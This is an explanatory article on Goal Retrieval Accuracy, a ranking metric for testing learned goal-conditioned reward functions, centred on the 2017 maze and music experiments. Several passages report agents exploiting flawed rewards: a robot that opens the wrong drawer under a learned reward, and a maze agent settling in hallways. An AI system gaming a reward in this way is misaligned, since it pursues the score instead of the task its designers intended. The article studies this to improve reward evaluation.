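# Goal Retrieval Accuracy: Testing a Learned Reward Function by Whether It Picks Out the Right Goal

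## Rewards, goals and the problem of testing a learned reward

Goal Retrieval Accuracy (GRA) measures how well a learned reward function identifies which goal a situation fulfils. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Edwards, Sood and Isbell (2017) proposed the measure in *Cross-Domain Perceptual Reward Functions* to test a reward function on many goals without training a program on each one. One of their two test problems was a maze with coloured rooms. A maze with a green room, a blue room and a yellow room, joined by corridors, can also illustrate the basic terms.

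### How rewards become behaviour

Researchers call the learner an agent. In the maze, the agent is a dot that can move up, down, left or right, and these moves are its actions. The state is the situation at one moment, here a picture of the maze showing where the agent is. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. After every move the agent receives a reward, a number that a reward function computes from the state. To send the agent to the blue room, a programmer can write a reward function that gives 1 when the agent is there and 0 when it is anywhere else.

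The agent does not simply chase the next reward. It tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all the rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. So the agent prefers the shorter route, even though the programmer never specified a preference for speed.

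There are two main ways to get from rewards to a policy. Value-based methods estimate a quantity Q(s, a), the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. In a maze where each move has a certain outcome, the correct values satisfy

Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward for the move, s′ is the state it leads to, and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. At first the agent wanders. Sooner or later it stumbles into the blue room, and its estimate for the last move goes up. On later visits the increase spreads backwards, to the move before that one and then to the junction further back, until the agent can reach the room from anywhere by taking the action with the highest Q. Policy-based methods work on the policy directly, changing its parameters so that actions with high returns become more probable.

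Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) note in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that, in the usual setup, an agent receives rewards for its moves but has no access to the function that produced them. A mistaken reward therefore shapes the agent's policy just as a correct one does.

### Tasks, goals and goal specifications

The task in the maze is to go to a particular room. The goal is the particular room, say the blue one. Edwards and colleagues describe a goal as "a specific instance of a task" and give the example of furniture: building furniture is the task, and a chair, a table or a bench is the goal. (Usage varies. Colas and colleagues reserve "task" for one complete problem including its reward, so for them each room would make a separate task.)

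A goal specification is the form in which someone gives the goal to the reward function. For example, the goal of reaching the blue room could be specified by a photograph of the room, a recording of the words "Go to the blue room", the same sentence in writing, or the sign-language handshape for the letter B. Only the photograph looks like the maze.

Without a way to use such specifications, somebody has to write a reward for each goal. The function that gives 1 in the blue room needs that room's coordinates, and each new goal or maze needs new ones. This is a nuisance with three rooms and much worse in richer problems. Edwards and colleagues suggest that a person might be willing to define rewards for all the cuts, holes and bindings in one table, but would be unlikely to do so for every type of furniture. On a real robot, there may be no coordinates to use. *From Demonstrations to Rewards*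 (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) describes hand-written rewards that detect a successful placement by tracking coloured pixels in part of a camera image, and calls the need to specify rewards by hand a major bottleneck.

Experts also struggle to get such functions right the first time. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that researchers behind eight publications on self-driving explained how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the agent learned something satisfactory. Language models can now write the reward code, but the process still involves trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows one round of a method called Eureka, in which a language model wrote eight candidate rewards for a simulated robot that had to press a button. All eight passed the preliminary checks.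 Eureka then trained a policy on each for a million steps, and the success rates ranged from 0% to 89%.

### Learning one reward for every goal

The alternative is a goal-conditioned reward R(s, g), which takes a state s and a goal specification g and returns a number that measures how well s fulfils g. The function stays the same for the whole task, and the user changes the goal by changing g.

The difficulty is that s may be a picture of a maze and g a sound recording, and it isn't obvious how to compare the two. The standard answer uses encoders. An encoder is a neural network that turns its input into a list of numbers of fixed length, and the list is the input's embedding. One encoder, φ, handles states. Another, ψ, handles specifications. Both produce lists of the same length (100 numbers in the maze networks of Edwards and colleagues), so a program can multiply the two lists entry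 by entry and add up the products. This sum is the dot product, and it serves as the reward:

R(s, g) = φ(s) · ψ(g) = φ₁(s)ψ₁(g) + φ₂(s)ψ₂(g) + …

The dot product is large when the two lists have large entries in the same places. As an invented example, suppose embeddings have only two entries, the recording for the blue room has the embedding (2, 0), and the recording for the yellow room has (0, 2). Three states might then give the following results.

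| Where the agent stands | Embedding of the state | Reward for "blue" | Reward for "yellow" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blue room | (0.9, 0.2) | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Yellow room | (0.5, 0.8) | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Corridor | (1.0, 0.9) | 2.0 | 1.8 |

Leave the corridor aside for a moment. An untrained encoder produces arbitrary numbers, and it takes matched pairs to make them meaningful. A matched pair is a state together with a specification that belongs to it, such as a picture of the agent in the blue room and a recording of the command for the blue room. Edwards and colleagues draw two matched pairs at random, (sᵢ, gᵢ) and (sⱼ, gⱼ), and compute a loss, which is a penalty that training tries to reduce:

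L = max(0, R(sⱼ, gᵢ) − R(sᵢ, gᵢ) + 1) + max(0, R(sᵢ, gⱼ) − R(sᵢ, gᵢ) + 1)

The loss falls to zero once the matched pair (sᵢ, gᵢ) outscores both mismatched combinations by at least 1. With blue as i and yellow as j, the first term is 1.0 − 1.8 + 1 = 0.2. The second is 0.4 − 1.8 + 1 = −0.4, which the maximum raises to 0, so the loss is 0.2. Training then changes the networks slightly so that, under the command for blue, the picture of the yellow room scores lower relative to the picture of the blue room.

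Many other learned rewards divide the dot product by the lengths of the two embeddings, which gives the cosine similarity, a number between −1 and 1 that depends only on their directions. *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues, 2018) uses the cosine similarity with negative values set to zero, and trains the embedding to pick out the true goal from a few decoys. Murphy describes MineCLIP, a reward for the video game Minecraft that compares a sentence with the last several frames of play, because a single frame often doesn't show whether the agent has done something like shearing a sheep.

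Training on matched pairs determines which specifications go with which states, but not directly what the reward should be in a state that belongs to no pair, such as the corridor. The encoder still produces an embedding for the corridor, and the dot product turns it into a reward.

### Why a learned reward is hard to test

The obvious way to test a learned reward is to train an agent on it and watch what the agent does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method and note that it often requires a lot of computation. A goal-conditioned reward multiplies the computation, because each goal needs its own training run or at least its own evaluation.

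Failure is also hard to interpret. If the agent never reaches the blue room, the reward may be wrong, or it may be fine and the learning algorithm may have failed to find a good policy. For this reason, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) argue in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* for examining the reward directly. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) makes the same criticism of judging rewards by the policies they produce.

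One easy test of a learned reward is to compute it on a sample of states and check whether the values look sensible. This catches many errors, but an agent in training does not stay within the sample. It goes wherever the reward is high, including places where the reward is high by mistake. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states that, for language models, a learned reward can be accurate on average and optimisation can still concentrate on the regions where its error is large and positive.

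Gleave and colleagues built a reward to demonstrate this, in a maze where the agent must get round a wall to a goal. Their "Mirage" reward equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random wandering rarely reaches that spot. On moves sampled from random wandering, their distance measure scored Mirage as closer to the true reward than a learned reward that trained a near-expert agent. An agent trained on Mirage earned an average true return (closer to zero is better) of −30.4, against −5.19 for one trained on the true reward. Sampling from a mixture of random and expert behaviour exposed the fault, so the measure's result depends heavily on the choice of test states.

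Current robot rewards have similar faults, though nobody designed them. These rewards often come from vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. *RoboReward* (Lee et al., 2026) found that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, gave full marks to a robot that held an object above a towel without clearly putting it down, but 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer as asked. Gumbsch and colleagues trained an agent to fit a nut onto a peg using only such a model's judgements as the reward. The reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the task.

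That failure is easy to spot by checking for success, but Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a much less visible one in *CriticHack*. They told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer and trained it on Robometer, a learned reward that scores camera images against an instruction. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but the share of runs in which the robot failed and opened the upper drawer instead also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised the success rate by 13.9 points and left the rate of wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged.

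A check before training would also have looked reassuring, because a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure about 85% of the time. But in most of the failures the robot had achieved very little, so they were easy to score low. Against failures where the robot opened the wrong drawer, successes scored higher only about 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

### Recognition, ranking and training

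"Is this reward any good?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether the reward recognises goals, which Goal Retrieval Accuracy (GRA) measures. GRA takes a state that fulfils some goal, computes its reward under every goal, and checks whether the right goal gives the highest reward. In the invented table, this means comparing the values along a row. The blue room gets 1.8 for blue and 0.4 for yellow, and the yellow room gets 1.6 for yellow and 1.0 for blue, so the reward recognises both goals.

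Reading down a column shows whether the reward ranks states usefully for a single goal, and in this table it does not. Under the command for blue, the corridor gets 2.0 and the blue room gets 1.8. If the episode does not end when the agent reaches the room, an agent that stands in the corridor forever collects 2.0 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 200, and one that stands in the blue room forever collects 180. The best policy under this reward is to stay out of the blue room, even though the reward identifies both rooms correctly.

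Some existing checks use rankings of this kind, usually of whole runs. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) scores a learned reward by how closely its ranking of 500 runs matches the true reward's ranking. Before training on a candidate reward, CARD, one of the methods in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, checks whether the reward ranks successful runs above failed ones.

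People ultimately care about whether an agent trained on the reward does the task. This depends on the learning algorithm, the length of training and the maze as well as on the reward. The hand-written function that gives 1 in the blue room and 0 elsewhere ranks the right room highest, but an agent in a large maze may still learn nothing from it, because it can wander for a very long time receiving only zeros. Murphy lists this problem as sparse reward.

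A trained agent can also succeed on a reward that ranks states wrongly. Suppose, in an example adapted from Gleave and colleagues, that a user most wants the agent in the green room, then the blue room, then the yellow room. The learned reward puts green first but ranks yellow above blue. An agent trained on it goes to the green room and passes the test. If someone later walls off the green room, an agent that maximises the same reward will go to the yellow one.

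## How the score is computed, and what it takes from image retrieval

Edwards and colleagues define Goal Retrieval Accuracy in one sentence: it measures whether the highest reward for an unseen state falls on the correct goal. An unseen state is one that played no part in training the reward function. For N such states, s₁ to s_N, and n candidate goals, g₁ to gₙ,

GRA = (1/N) × the number of states sᵢ for which the goal gⱼ with the largest R(sᵢ, gⱼ) is the correct one.

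A score of 1 means the reward function picked out the right goal for every state. Picking uniformly at random from n candidates would score about 1/n.

The calculation needs matched pairs and a trained reward function, but no agent:

1. Set some matched pairs aside and train the reward function on the others.
2. Run every state in the held-out pairs through the state encoder φ, and every candidate goal specification through the specification encoder ψ.
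3. Take the dot product of each state's embedding with each specification's embedding. Write these rewards into a score table with one row per state and one column per candidate goal.
4. Find the largest entry in each row.
5. Compare the goal at the head of that column with the goal the state really fulfils. Mark the row 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't.
6. Average the marks.

The same procedure can test a reward function without embeddings, such as a vision-language model that takes the picture and the instruction together, by skipping step 2 and filling in the table one entry at a time.

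Each row contributes a 1 or a 0, so the score has the sampling error of any proportion. If the held-out states are independent draws, the standard error is √(GRA × (1 − GRA)/N), where N is the number of states. For a score of 0.9, that is 0.03 with 100 states and about 0.004 with 5,000, the number of unseen pairs Edwards and colleagues used.

### Reading the table by rows and by columns

In an invented example, the maze has a fourth, red room, and there is one unseen picture of the agent in each room. The candidate goals are the four spoken commands.

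| State | "green" | "blue" | "yellow" | "red" | Goal with the largest reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green room | 1.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | green |
| Blue room | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | blue |
| Yellow room | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 | yellow |
| Red room | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 | yellow |
| State with the largest reward | green room | yellow room | yellow room | yellow room | |

GRA is the fraction of rows whose largest entry is under the right command. Three of the four rows meet this condition, but the picture of the red room has its largest entry under "yellow". The score is 3/4 = 0.75, compared with a chance level of 0.25.

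The same sixteen numbers can also be used to find which state gets the most reward under a given command, by taking the largest entry in each column. The correct room gets the most reward under the green and yellow commands, but the yellow room gets the most under both the blue and red commands, so the score by columns is 2/4 = 0.5. Ranking the states for a fixed goal like this is called goal-to-state retrieval, while ranking the goals for a fixed state is called state-to-goal retrieval. GRA is a state-to-goal score, although an agent in training has one fixed goal and compares states.

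Both column errors come from the picture of the yellow room, which gets a high reward under every command. This causes no error along its row, where its rewards are compared only with one another and the one for "yellow" is still the largest. Down the columns, its rewards are compared with those of other states, and its reward of 1.8 under "blue" exceeds the blue room's 1.5. Conversely, a command that produced high rewards in every state would cause errors along the rows and none down the columns.

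With a dot-product reward, rows and columns can disagree because of the lengths of the state embeddings. The dot product is the cosine similarity multiplied by the lengths of the two embeddings. All entries in a row share the same state embedding, so its length scales them all equally and cannot change which is largest. Each entry in a column has a different state embedding, and an unusually long one can give the largest entry for commands that have little to do with that state. Using cosine similarity as the reward removes the effect of length, but rows and columns can still disagree because one state may have the highest cosine similarity to several commands.

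### Ranking as a test of image description

Edwards and colleagues took the idea of the metric from image retrieval, where a system ranks a collection of images by how well they match a query, such as a typed sentence or a recording. Researchers test such a system with queries whose correct match they already know, and check where that match appears in the ranking.

Recall@K is the share of queries whose correct match is among the K highest-ranked items. GRA is Recall@1, with states as the queries and candidate goals as the collection. Another summary, the median rank, is the middle value of the correct matches' positions, so lower is better.

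Mean average precision allows for queries with several correct matches. Precision is the share of correct items among those retrieved so far. In the Stanford NLP Group's definition, a query's average precision is the mean of the precisions measured at each correct item in the ranking, and mean average precision is the mean of that value over all queries. If a query has two correct matches, in positions 1 and 4, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. With a single correct match, the average precision is 1 divided by its position.

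In the example table, every correct match is in first or second place:

| Measure | Along rows (state-to-goal) | Down columns (goal-to-state) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall@1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Recall@2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Median rank | 1 | 1.5 |
| Mean average precision | 0.875 | 0.75 |

Around 2013, most researchers working on image description had their programs write new captions rather than rank existing ones, and people then judged the results. In *Framing Image Description as a Ranking Task*, Hodosh, Young and Hockenmaier (2013) objected that this mixes up two abilities, since a caption can fail because the program misread the picture or because it writes bad English. Each program also produces its own sentences, so people have to judge them afresh for every system and experiment. And one program may attempt a much more specific description than another, which makes their scores hard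 to compare.

Automatic marking didn't solve the problem. Hodosh and colleagues tested BLEU, a measure of how many words a sentence shares with reference sentences, against expert judgements. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, BLEU reached 0.72 when the references included the caption that a system could select. Agreement fell to 0.52 when the references were four other captions of the same photograph, and to 0.36 with only one other caption.

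They instead had each system rank a fixed pool of captions written by people. They collected 8,000 photographs with five captions each, trained on 6,000 photographs and tested on 1,000, using one caption per test photograph. Each system ranked all 1,000 captions for each photograph, a task called annotation, and all 1,000 photographs for each caption, a task called search. The best of their 30 systems put the original caption first for 8.3% of photographs and the original photograph first for 7.6% of captions, compared with 0.1% for random picking. The median rank of the original item was 34 for annotation and 38 for search.

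The pool made the systems comparable and the scoring automatic, but Recall@1 was the crudest of the automatic measures, partly because it is too strict. The best system had a Recall@1 of 8.3%, but experts found that its top caption described the photograph without any error in 11.0% of cases. Crowd workers, who allowed minor errors, accepted the top caption in 16.6% of cases. In half of the cases they accepted, the system had chosen a caption written for a different photograph.

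Recall@1 also misses real differences between systems. One of the systems measured the similarity of captions by the word sequences they shared, and an extended version also accounted for words with similar meanings. On annotation, their Recall@1 scores of 7.1% and 8.3% were not statistically distinguishable, but the median rank improved from 53 to 34. Harwath and Glass (2017) give a clearer example in *Learning word-like units from joint audio-visual analysis*. Their network for finding photographs from spoken captions had a Recall@1 of 0.112, and a version that used automatic transcripts of the same captions had 0.111. The Recall@10 scores were 0.431 and 0.525.

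GRA has the same weakness, since a near miss and a complete miss both count as 0. This matters little with three rooms, but with hundreds of songs the score would not distinguish a reward function that usually ranks the right song second from one that usually ranks it two-hundredth. Recall@5 and the median rank would show the difference, and both can be computed from the same score table without any further scoring.

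### Matching photographs with speech

The closest predecessor of the 2017 reward function is a system for matching photographs with speech. For *Unsupervised Learning of Spoken Language with Visual Context*, Harwath, Torralba and Glass (2016) paid online workers to describe photographs aloud and collected about 120,000 recordings. Their network has one branch for the photograph and one for the recording. The second branch receives the recording as a spectrogram, an image of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time. As in the 2017 reward, the score is the dot product of the two branches' embeddings.

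Harwath and colleagues trained the network by giving each matched pair two impostors, a photograph and a recording from other pairs. Edwards and colleagues adopted their loss, but replaced photographs with states and recordings with goal specifications, and took both impostors from a single other pair. They also replaced the specialised sound branch with a general image network. Spectrograms, sheet music and photographs of handshapes are all images, so the same design could handle every kind of goal specification they tried, but they still had to train a new reward function for each kind.

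The part of this loss with the impostor specification compares two entries in the same row of the score table, and the part with the impostor state compares two entries in the same column. So Edwards and colleagues trained their reward on both comparisons, using states from matched pairs, and then tested it with a metric that uses only the rows.

Harwath and colleagues held back 1,000 pairs, ranked all 1,000 photographs for each recording, and then ranked all 1,000 recordings for each photograph. If a photograph stands for a state and a recording for a goal specification, ranking recordings corresponds to GRA and ranking photographs corresponds to goal-to-state retrieval.

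The two directions often give different scores, and sometimes a different network scores best. The table shows Recall@1 for two of the 2016 networks and for two from a follow-up, *Jointly Discovering Visual Objects and Spoken Words from Raw Sensory Input* (Harwath, Recasens and colleagues, 2018). One of the 2016 networks condenses a recording into one embedding by averaging over its length, and the other does so by taking the maximum. The 2018 networks compare small patches of the photograph with short stretches of the recording. One finds the best-matching patch for each stretch, and the other finds the best-matching stretch for each patch.

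| Network | Recording given, find the photograph | Photograph given, find the recording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016, average over the recording | 0.066 | 0.082 |
| 2016, maximum over the recording | 0.068 | 0.061 |
| 2018, each stretch of sound takes its best patch | 0.200 | 0.127 |
| 2018, each patch takes its best stretch of sound | 0.147 | 0.139 |

In the middle column, the 2018 network in which each stretch of sound picks a patch found the right photograph for 53 more recordings out of 1,000 than the other 2018 network did. In the right-hand column, the other network found the right recording for 12 more photographs out of 1,000. That difference could easily be luck, but the first network's large advantage is gone. A published score in one direction is therefore weak evidence about the other, even for the same network and the same test pairs.

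### What applies to rewards and what doesn't

Much of the method comes directly from image retrieval. A goal-conditioned reward and a retrieval system can share an architecture with two encoders and a common embedding space. Both learn from matched pairs, and both are tested on whether the true match ranks above the alternatives.

The reason for using a ranking test also partly carries over from image retrieval. Hodosh and colleagues wanted to test whether a program could tell which captions fit a picture without also testing its English. Edwards and colleagues wanted to know whether a reward function recognises goals without running a learning algorithm for each one. Both ranking tests isolate one component of a larger system. The caption test leaves out mainly grammar and style, which belong to a separate component that writes the sentences. GRA, however, leaves out much of the reward function's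 own behaviour as well as the learning algorithm.

An image search ends when the user takes the top photograph, and the scores have no further use. The system can return only photographs in the collection, so a test on that collection covers every possible answer. A reward function, however, has to score every step the agent takes, including steps through the corridors, which appear in no matched pair. Edwards and colleagues proposed that future training should include random states from the maze as well as goal images.

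The size of the rewards also matters, and ranking metrics don't measure it. Suppose that under the command for blue, a reward function gives 1.0 in the corridor and 1.5 in the blue room, and that the episode ends when the agent enters the blue room. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that stays in the corridor forever collects 1.0/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and one that walks into the room collects only 1.5, so the agent will stay outside. Subtracting 3 from every reward changes this. Staying in the corridor now gives −2.0 per step, which adds up to −200, and entering the room gives −1.5, so the agent goes straight in. The two reward functions would be interchangeable in image search, because the subtraction doesn't change any ranking, along the rows or down the columns, and so Recall@K, the median rank and mean average precision stay the same.

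### What a report of the score has to state

A complete report of the worked example might read "GRA 0.75, state-to-goal, four candidate commands, one per room; a match means the right colour; ties count as errors." Leaving out any of these details makes the number ambiguous. Edwards and colleagues specify the direction in their definition, but not the candidate set, the treatment of ties or what counts as a match.

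The score depends on the candidate set because a wrong goal can only be picked if it is among the candidates. If the tester drops "yellow" from the list of commands but keeps the picture of the red room, "red" gets the largest reward for that picture and the error disappears, even though the reward function hasn't changed.

The rule for handling ties can decide the whole score. A reward function that returns 0 for every state and goal gets a GRA of 1 if the program marks a row correct whenever no other goal scores higher than the right one, but 0 if the right goal has to score strictly higher than all the others. Many programs take the first of several equal entries, which makes the score depend on the order of the columns. Choosing at random among the tied goals gives 1/n on average, which is the fairest result for a function that carries no information.

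Dot products of long embeddings rarely tie. Ties are much more likely with rewards that set negative similarities to zero, as those of Warde-Farley and colleagues do, or that are whole-number scores out of five. When Hodosh and colleagues merged fifteen rankings into one, they ordered tied items by their median rank across the fifteen.

The score depends on what counts as a match. Suppose the candidates are six recordings, two each of the commands for green, blue and yellow, and each state is paired with one particular recording. A reward function that recognises colours perfectly may still pick either recording of "blue". It will score about 0.5 if a match means the same item, but 1 if a match means the same class, here the same colour. The chance level also rises from 1/6 to 1/3. Edwards and colleagues give a random baseline of 0.342 for the maze, which suggests that they matched by colour,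 since a random pick from thousands of pairs would almost never be the one correct item.

Image retrieval tests usually count a result as correct only if it was originally paired with the query. This can mark correct results as wrong, because a caption such as "A surfer is riding a wave" fits many photographs. In the test set of Hodosh and colleagues, crowd workers found 2,031 suitable matches besides the 1,000 original ones, and 252 of the 1,000 captions described four or more photographs. In *Large-scale representation learning from visually grounded untranscribed speech*, Ilharco, Zhang and Baldridge (2019) asked people to judge the top five results from two of their models, and recall rose consistently when correct but unlabelled matches were counted.

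*ECCV Caption* (2022) found many correct matches missing from the labels of MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. It reports 3.6 times as many correct captions for photographs as the original labels contain, and 8.5 times as many correct photographs for captions. The omissions also affect how models rank. The paper ranked 25 models by Recall@1 on the original labels, then by a form of mean average precision on the corrected ones. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.47, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, so they agreed on roughly three out of four pairs of models.

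Unlabelled matches can also harm training, because the loss treats any pairing not labelled as a match as wrong. Two pairs drawn at random from a maze with three colours will often show the same colour, and the loss then lowers the reward for a correct combination. To avoid this, Ilharco and colleagues used a mask. They computed a table of scores for each batch of training pairs and trained the network to find the true match in every row and column, leaving out any other entry known to be a match. The mask only covers labelled matches, so whoever builds the data has to decide what counts as the same goal before training begins.

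## The 2017 experiments that introduced the metric

Goal Retrieval Accuracy first appeared in May 2017, in a paper mainly about a new kind of reward called a Cross-Domain Perceptual Reward. A domain here is the setting an image comes from, so a photograph of a hand and a picture of a maze belong to different domains. Edwards and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology wanted people to be able to give an agent its goal in whatever form came easily, such as a hand sign or a page of sheet music. They used the metric to check the reward on thousands of pairs, then trained agents on four goals to see whether the reward worked in practice.

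### From a fixed comparison to a learned one

An earlier version of the idea used a reward that was not learned. In *Perceptual Reward Functions*, Edwards, Isbell and Takanishi (2016) rewarded an agent for making its screen look like a goal picture. Their program summarised the screen and the goal picture by the positions and directions of their edges, measured the distance D between the two summaries, and gave a reward of 1/e^D, which is 1 when the summaries are identical and falls towards 0 as D grows. For Breakout, a game in which the player clears bricks by bouncing a ball off a paddle, the goal picture was a black screen. For Flappy Bird, it was a screenshot with the bird dragged into the gap between two pipes.

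Two problems in the 2016 experiments are relevant to the later paper. First, the reward was always positive, so an agent earned something even while doing the wrong thing and might have no incentive to finish a task. The experiments limited the number of steps and left the problem for future work. Second, it was hard to judge the reward by how well the agent played. An agent in these games earns reward for as long as it stays alive, so even a poor measure of similarity would encourage it to survive. The researchers therefore played the games themselves and looked at which screens got the highest and lowest rewards. GRA is a more systematic check of the same kind that counts how often the reward function picks out the right goal.

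Comparing edges only works if the goal picture and the agent's screen share shapes. A spectrogram of the words "Go to the blue room" looks nothing like a maze, so the 2017 reward function had to learn which pictures belong together. Its encoders for states and goal pictures have the same layers but separate weights. For the maze, each encoder has two layers of image filters, followed by two layers that reduce the result to 400 numbers and then to an embedding of 100. For the music task, each embedding has 2,048 numbers.

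### What the loss trains

The loss uses two matched pairs, (sᵢ, gᵢ) and (sⱼ, gⱼ). Its first term compares the two states under the goal gᵢ, and its second compares the two goals in the state sᵢ. The second term is the same comparison used in GRA, but with only one wrong goal at a time.

If training brings the loss to zero for every choice of two pairs with different goals, the second term guarantees that R(sᵢ, gᵢ) is at least 1 higher than R(sᵢ, gⱼ) for every wrong goal gⱼ. The correct entry is then the largest in its row, so GRA on the training pairs is 1. Likewise, the first term makes the correct entry the largest in its column, so goal-to-state retrieval is also perfect. A high GRA on held-out pairs therefore mostly shows that the network learned what the loss trained it to do and that this generalized to new pictures.

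The loss and the metric still differ in two ways. GRA only requires the correct goal to be ahead by any amount, while the loss stays above zero until the lead reaches 1, which is why the invented two-room example had both rows right but a loss of 0.2. More importantly, the loss averages over the wrong goals, while GRA counts a row as wrong if even one of them beats the correct goal. With 500 candidates, a reward function could win 498 of the 499 comparisons in every row and still have a GRA of 0. With three candidates, good pairwise comparisons leave much less room for a low GRA.

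Both terms also use only states from matched pairs, so in the maze the loss ranks rooms against each other but never against hallways.

### The maze and the piano

Edwards and colleagues generated mazes at random, each with one to three rooms in green, blue or yellow. The agent had to get to the room of the right colour and stay there. One version of the reward took the goal as a photograph of the hand sign for the colour's first letter, drawn from an existing sign-language collection. Another took it as a spectrogram of a spoken command. The team recorded one command per colour and varied the pitch to get more samples.

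An episode lasted 1,000 steps whether or not the agent reached the correct room. Ending it on arrival would have required giving the program the goal's location, which the reward was meant to make unnecessary. The agent could start anywhere during training, but during evaluation it always started from the same room in a given maze. The experiments measured the percentage of time the agent spent in the correct room, so passing through added little to the score.

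In the music task, the agent played a synthesised piano. With each action, it chose one of seven keys, a to g, and either a whole note or a half note. The state was a spectrogram of what it had played so far. The goal was a song, given either as a spectrogram of a synthesised guitar playing it or as sheet music. The agent received its only reward when the episode ended, after four complete bars. If no note crosses a bar line, there are 56 ways to fill a bar (7 whole notes or 49 pairs of half notes), so there are 56⁴, or nearly ten million, possible songs, too many to train a separate agent on each.

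The experiments compared the learned rewards with two others. The first was the standard reward, which was 1 in the desired room and 0 elsewhere for the maze, and the percentage of correct notes for music. The second, a state-encoding reward, used a goal picture from the agent's own domain, such as the maze with the agent already in the right room. This reward was the negative distance between the features of that picture and those of the current state.

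### The scores

The test used 5,000 randomly drawn pairs that had played no part in training. These are the GRA scores:

| Goal specification | Random choice | State encoding | Cross-Domain Perceptual Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand sign | 0.342 | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| Speech | 0.342 | 1.0 | 0.986 |
| Guitar | 0.002 | 1.0 | 0.904 |
| Sheet music | 0.002 | 1.0 | 0.888 |

The state-encoding scores are 1.0 by construction, because the correct goal picture is the state itself. The distance is therefore zero and the reward is 0, while every different picture gets a negative reward. These scores don't show how well the features would match two different pictures of the same room, and Edwards and colleagues include them only for completeness. Each task really has only one state-encoding result, because this reward never uses the hand signs, the recordings or the sheet music.

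For all four specifications, the learned reward picks the right goal far more often than random choice does. Out of 5,000 states, the hand-sign reward picked the wrong goal for 100 and the speech reward for 70. The guitar reward made 480 errors and the sheet-music reward 560. The maze figures (hand signs and speech) aren't directly comparable with the music figures, because the random scores imply far more candidates in the music test. If the states are independent draws, the gap between hand signs and speech is a little over twice its standard error. The gap is probably real for these two trained networks, but it is small, and retraining might well reverse it.

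Both maze rewards scored well enough to look ready to use. Edwards and colleagues took the scores as evidence that the rewards were accurate and could generalise to unseen goals. However, there were only three colours, so an unseen pair was a new example of a familiar colour.

### The hand sign that failed

They then trained agents on each reward with deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the value Q(s, a) of each action from the picture of the current state. Every 100 episodes, they ran the learned policy to see how well it did. Each task had two test goals:

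| Goal specification | GRA | First goal | Second goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand sign | 0.98 | Blue room: did not work | Green room: worked well |
| Speech | 0.986 | Blue room: worked well | Green room: worked well |
| Guitar | 0.904 | Five-note song: high accuracy | Six-note song: lower accuracy |
| Sheet music | 0.888 | Five-note song: high accuracy | Six-note song: worse than random |

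The paper's most important result for anyone who wants to use GRA is the one for the hand sign and the blue room. The score was nearly perfect and almost the same as the score for speech, yet only one of the two rewards trained the agent to reach the blue room.

Confusion between hand signs is an unlikely cause. If the three colours were equally common in the test, about 1,667 of the 5,000 states showed a blue room. Even if all 100 errors were in those states, the reward would still have been right on 94% of them.

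A heat map of the rewards gives more direct evidence. Edwards and colleagues placed the agent at every location in a maze and coloured each one by the reward computed there. The reward was highest in the correct room for both speech and hand signs, but the hand-sign reward also had intermediate values in the hallways.

They suggest that these hallway rewards caused the failure. An agent that steps back and forth in a hallway collects a positive reward every time, so it can settle into what they call a locally suboptimal policy, which is better than similar policies but worse than going to the room. The state-encoding reward also had intermediate values in the hallways, but its rewards were never above 0, so an agent couldn't build up a positive total by going round in circles. This problem with positive rewards is much the same as the one in 2016, when a reward that was always positive gave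 agents a reason to keep going regardless of what they were doing.

The explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. The blue room still had the largest reward, and the episode didn't end when the agent got there, so an agent in the hallway would normally have earned more over 1,000 steps by walking into the room and staying. The hallway rewards would therefore have to have slowed or misdirected the learning, for instance because the agent found the hallway first and rarely explored beyond it. The training run may also just have gone badly. Repeating it several times would help distinguish these explanations, but Edwards and colleagues don't state how often they repeated theirs.

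The speech reward was also trained only on matched pairs, with no hallway states, yet it worked on both goals. Leaving the hallways out of training therefore doesn't necessarily make a reward fail. It does leave the reward's hallway values to chance, and a test on matched pairs doesn't measure those values.

Edwards and colleagues conclude that GRA "should not be the only metric for evaluating rewards" and recommend using several metrics. Their heat map is one useful second check. It needs no trained agent, and it covers the places an agent passes through on the way to the goal. It is practical in a small maze, where a program can put the agent at every location. They had no equivalent for music because rewards for music are harder to visualise.

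### Training on the states in between

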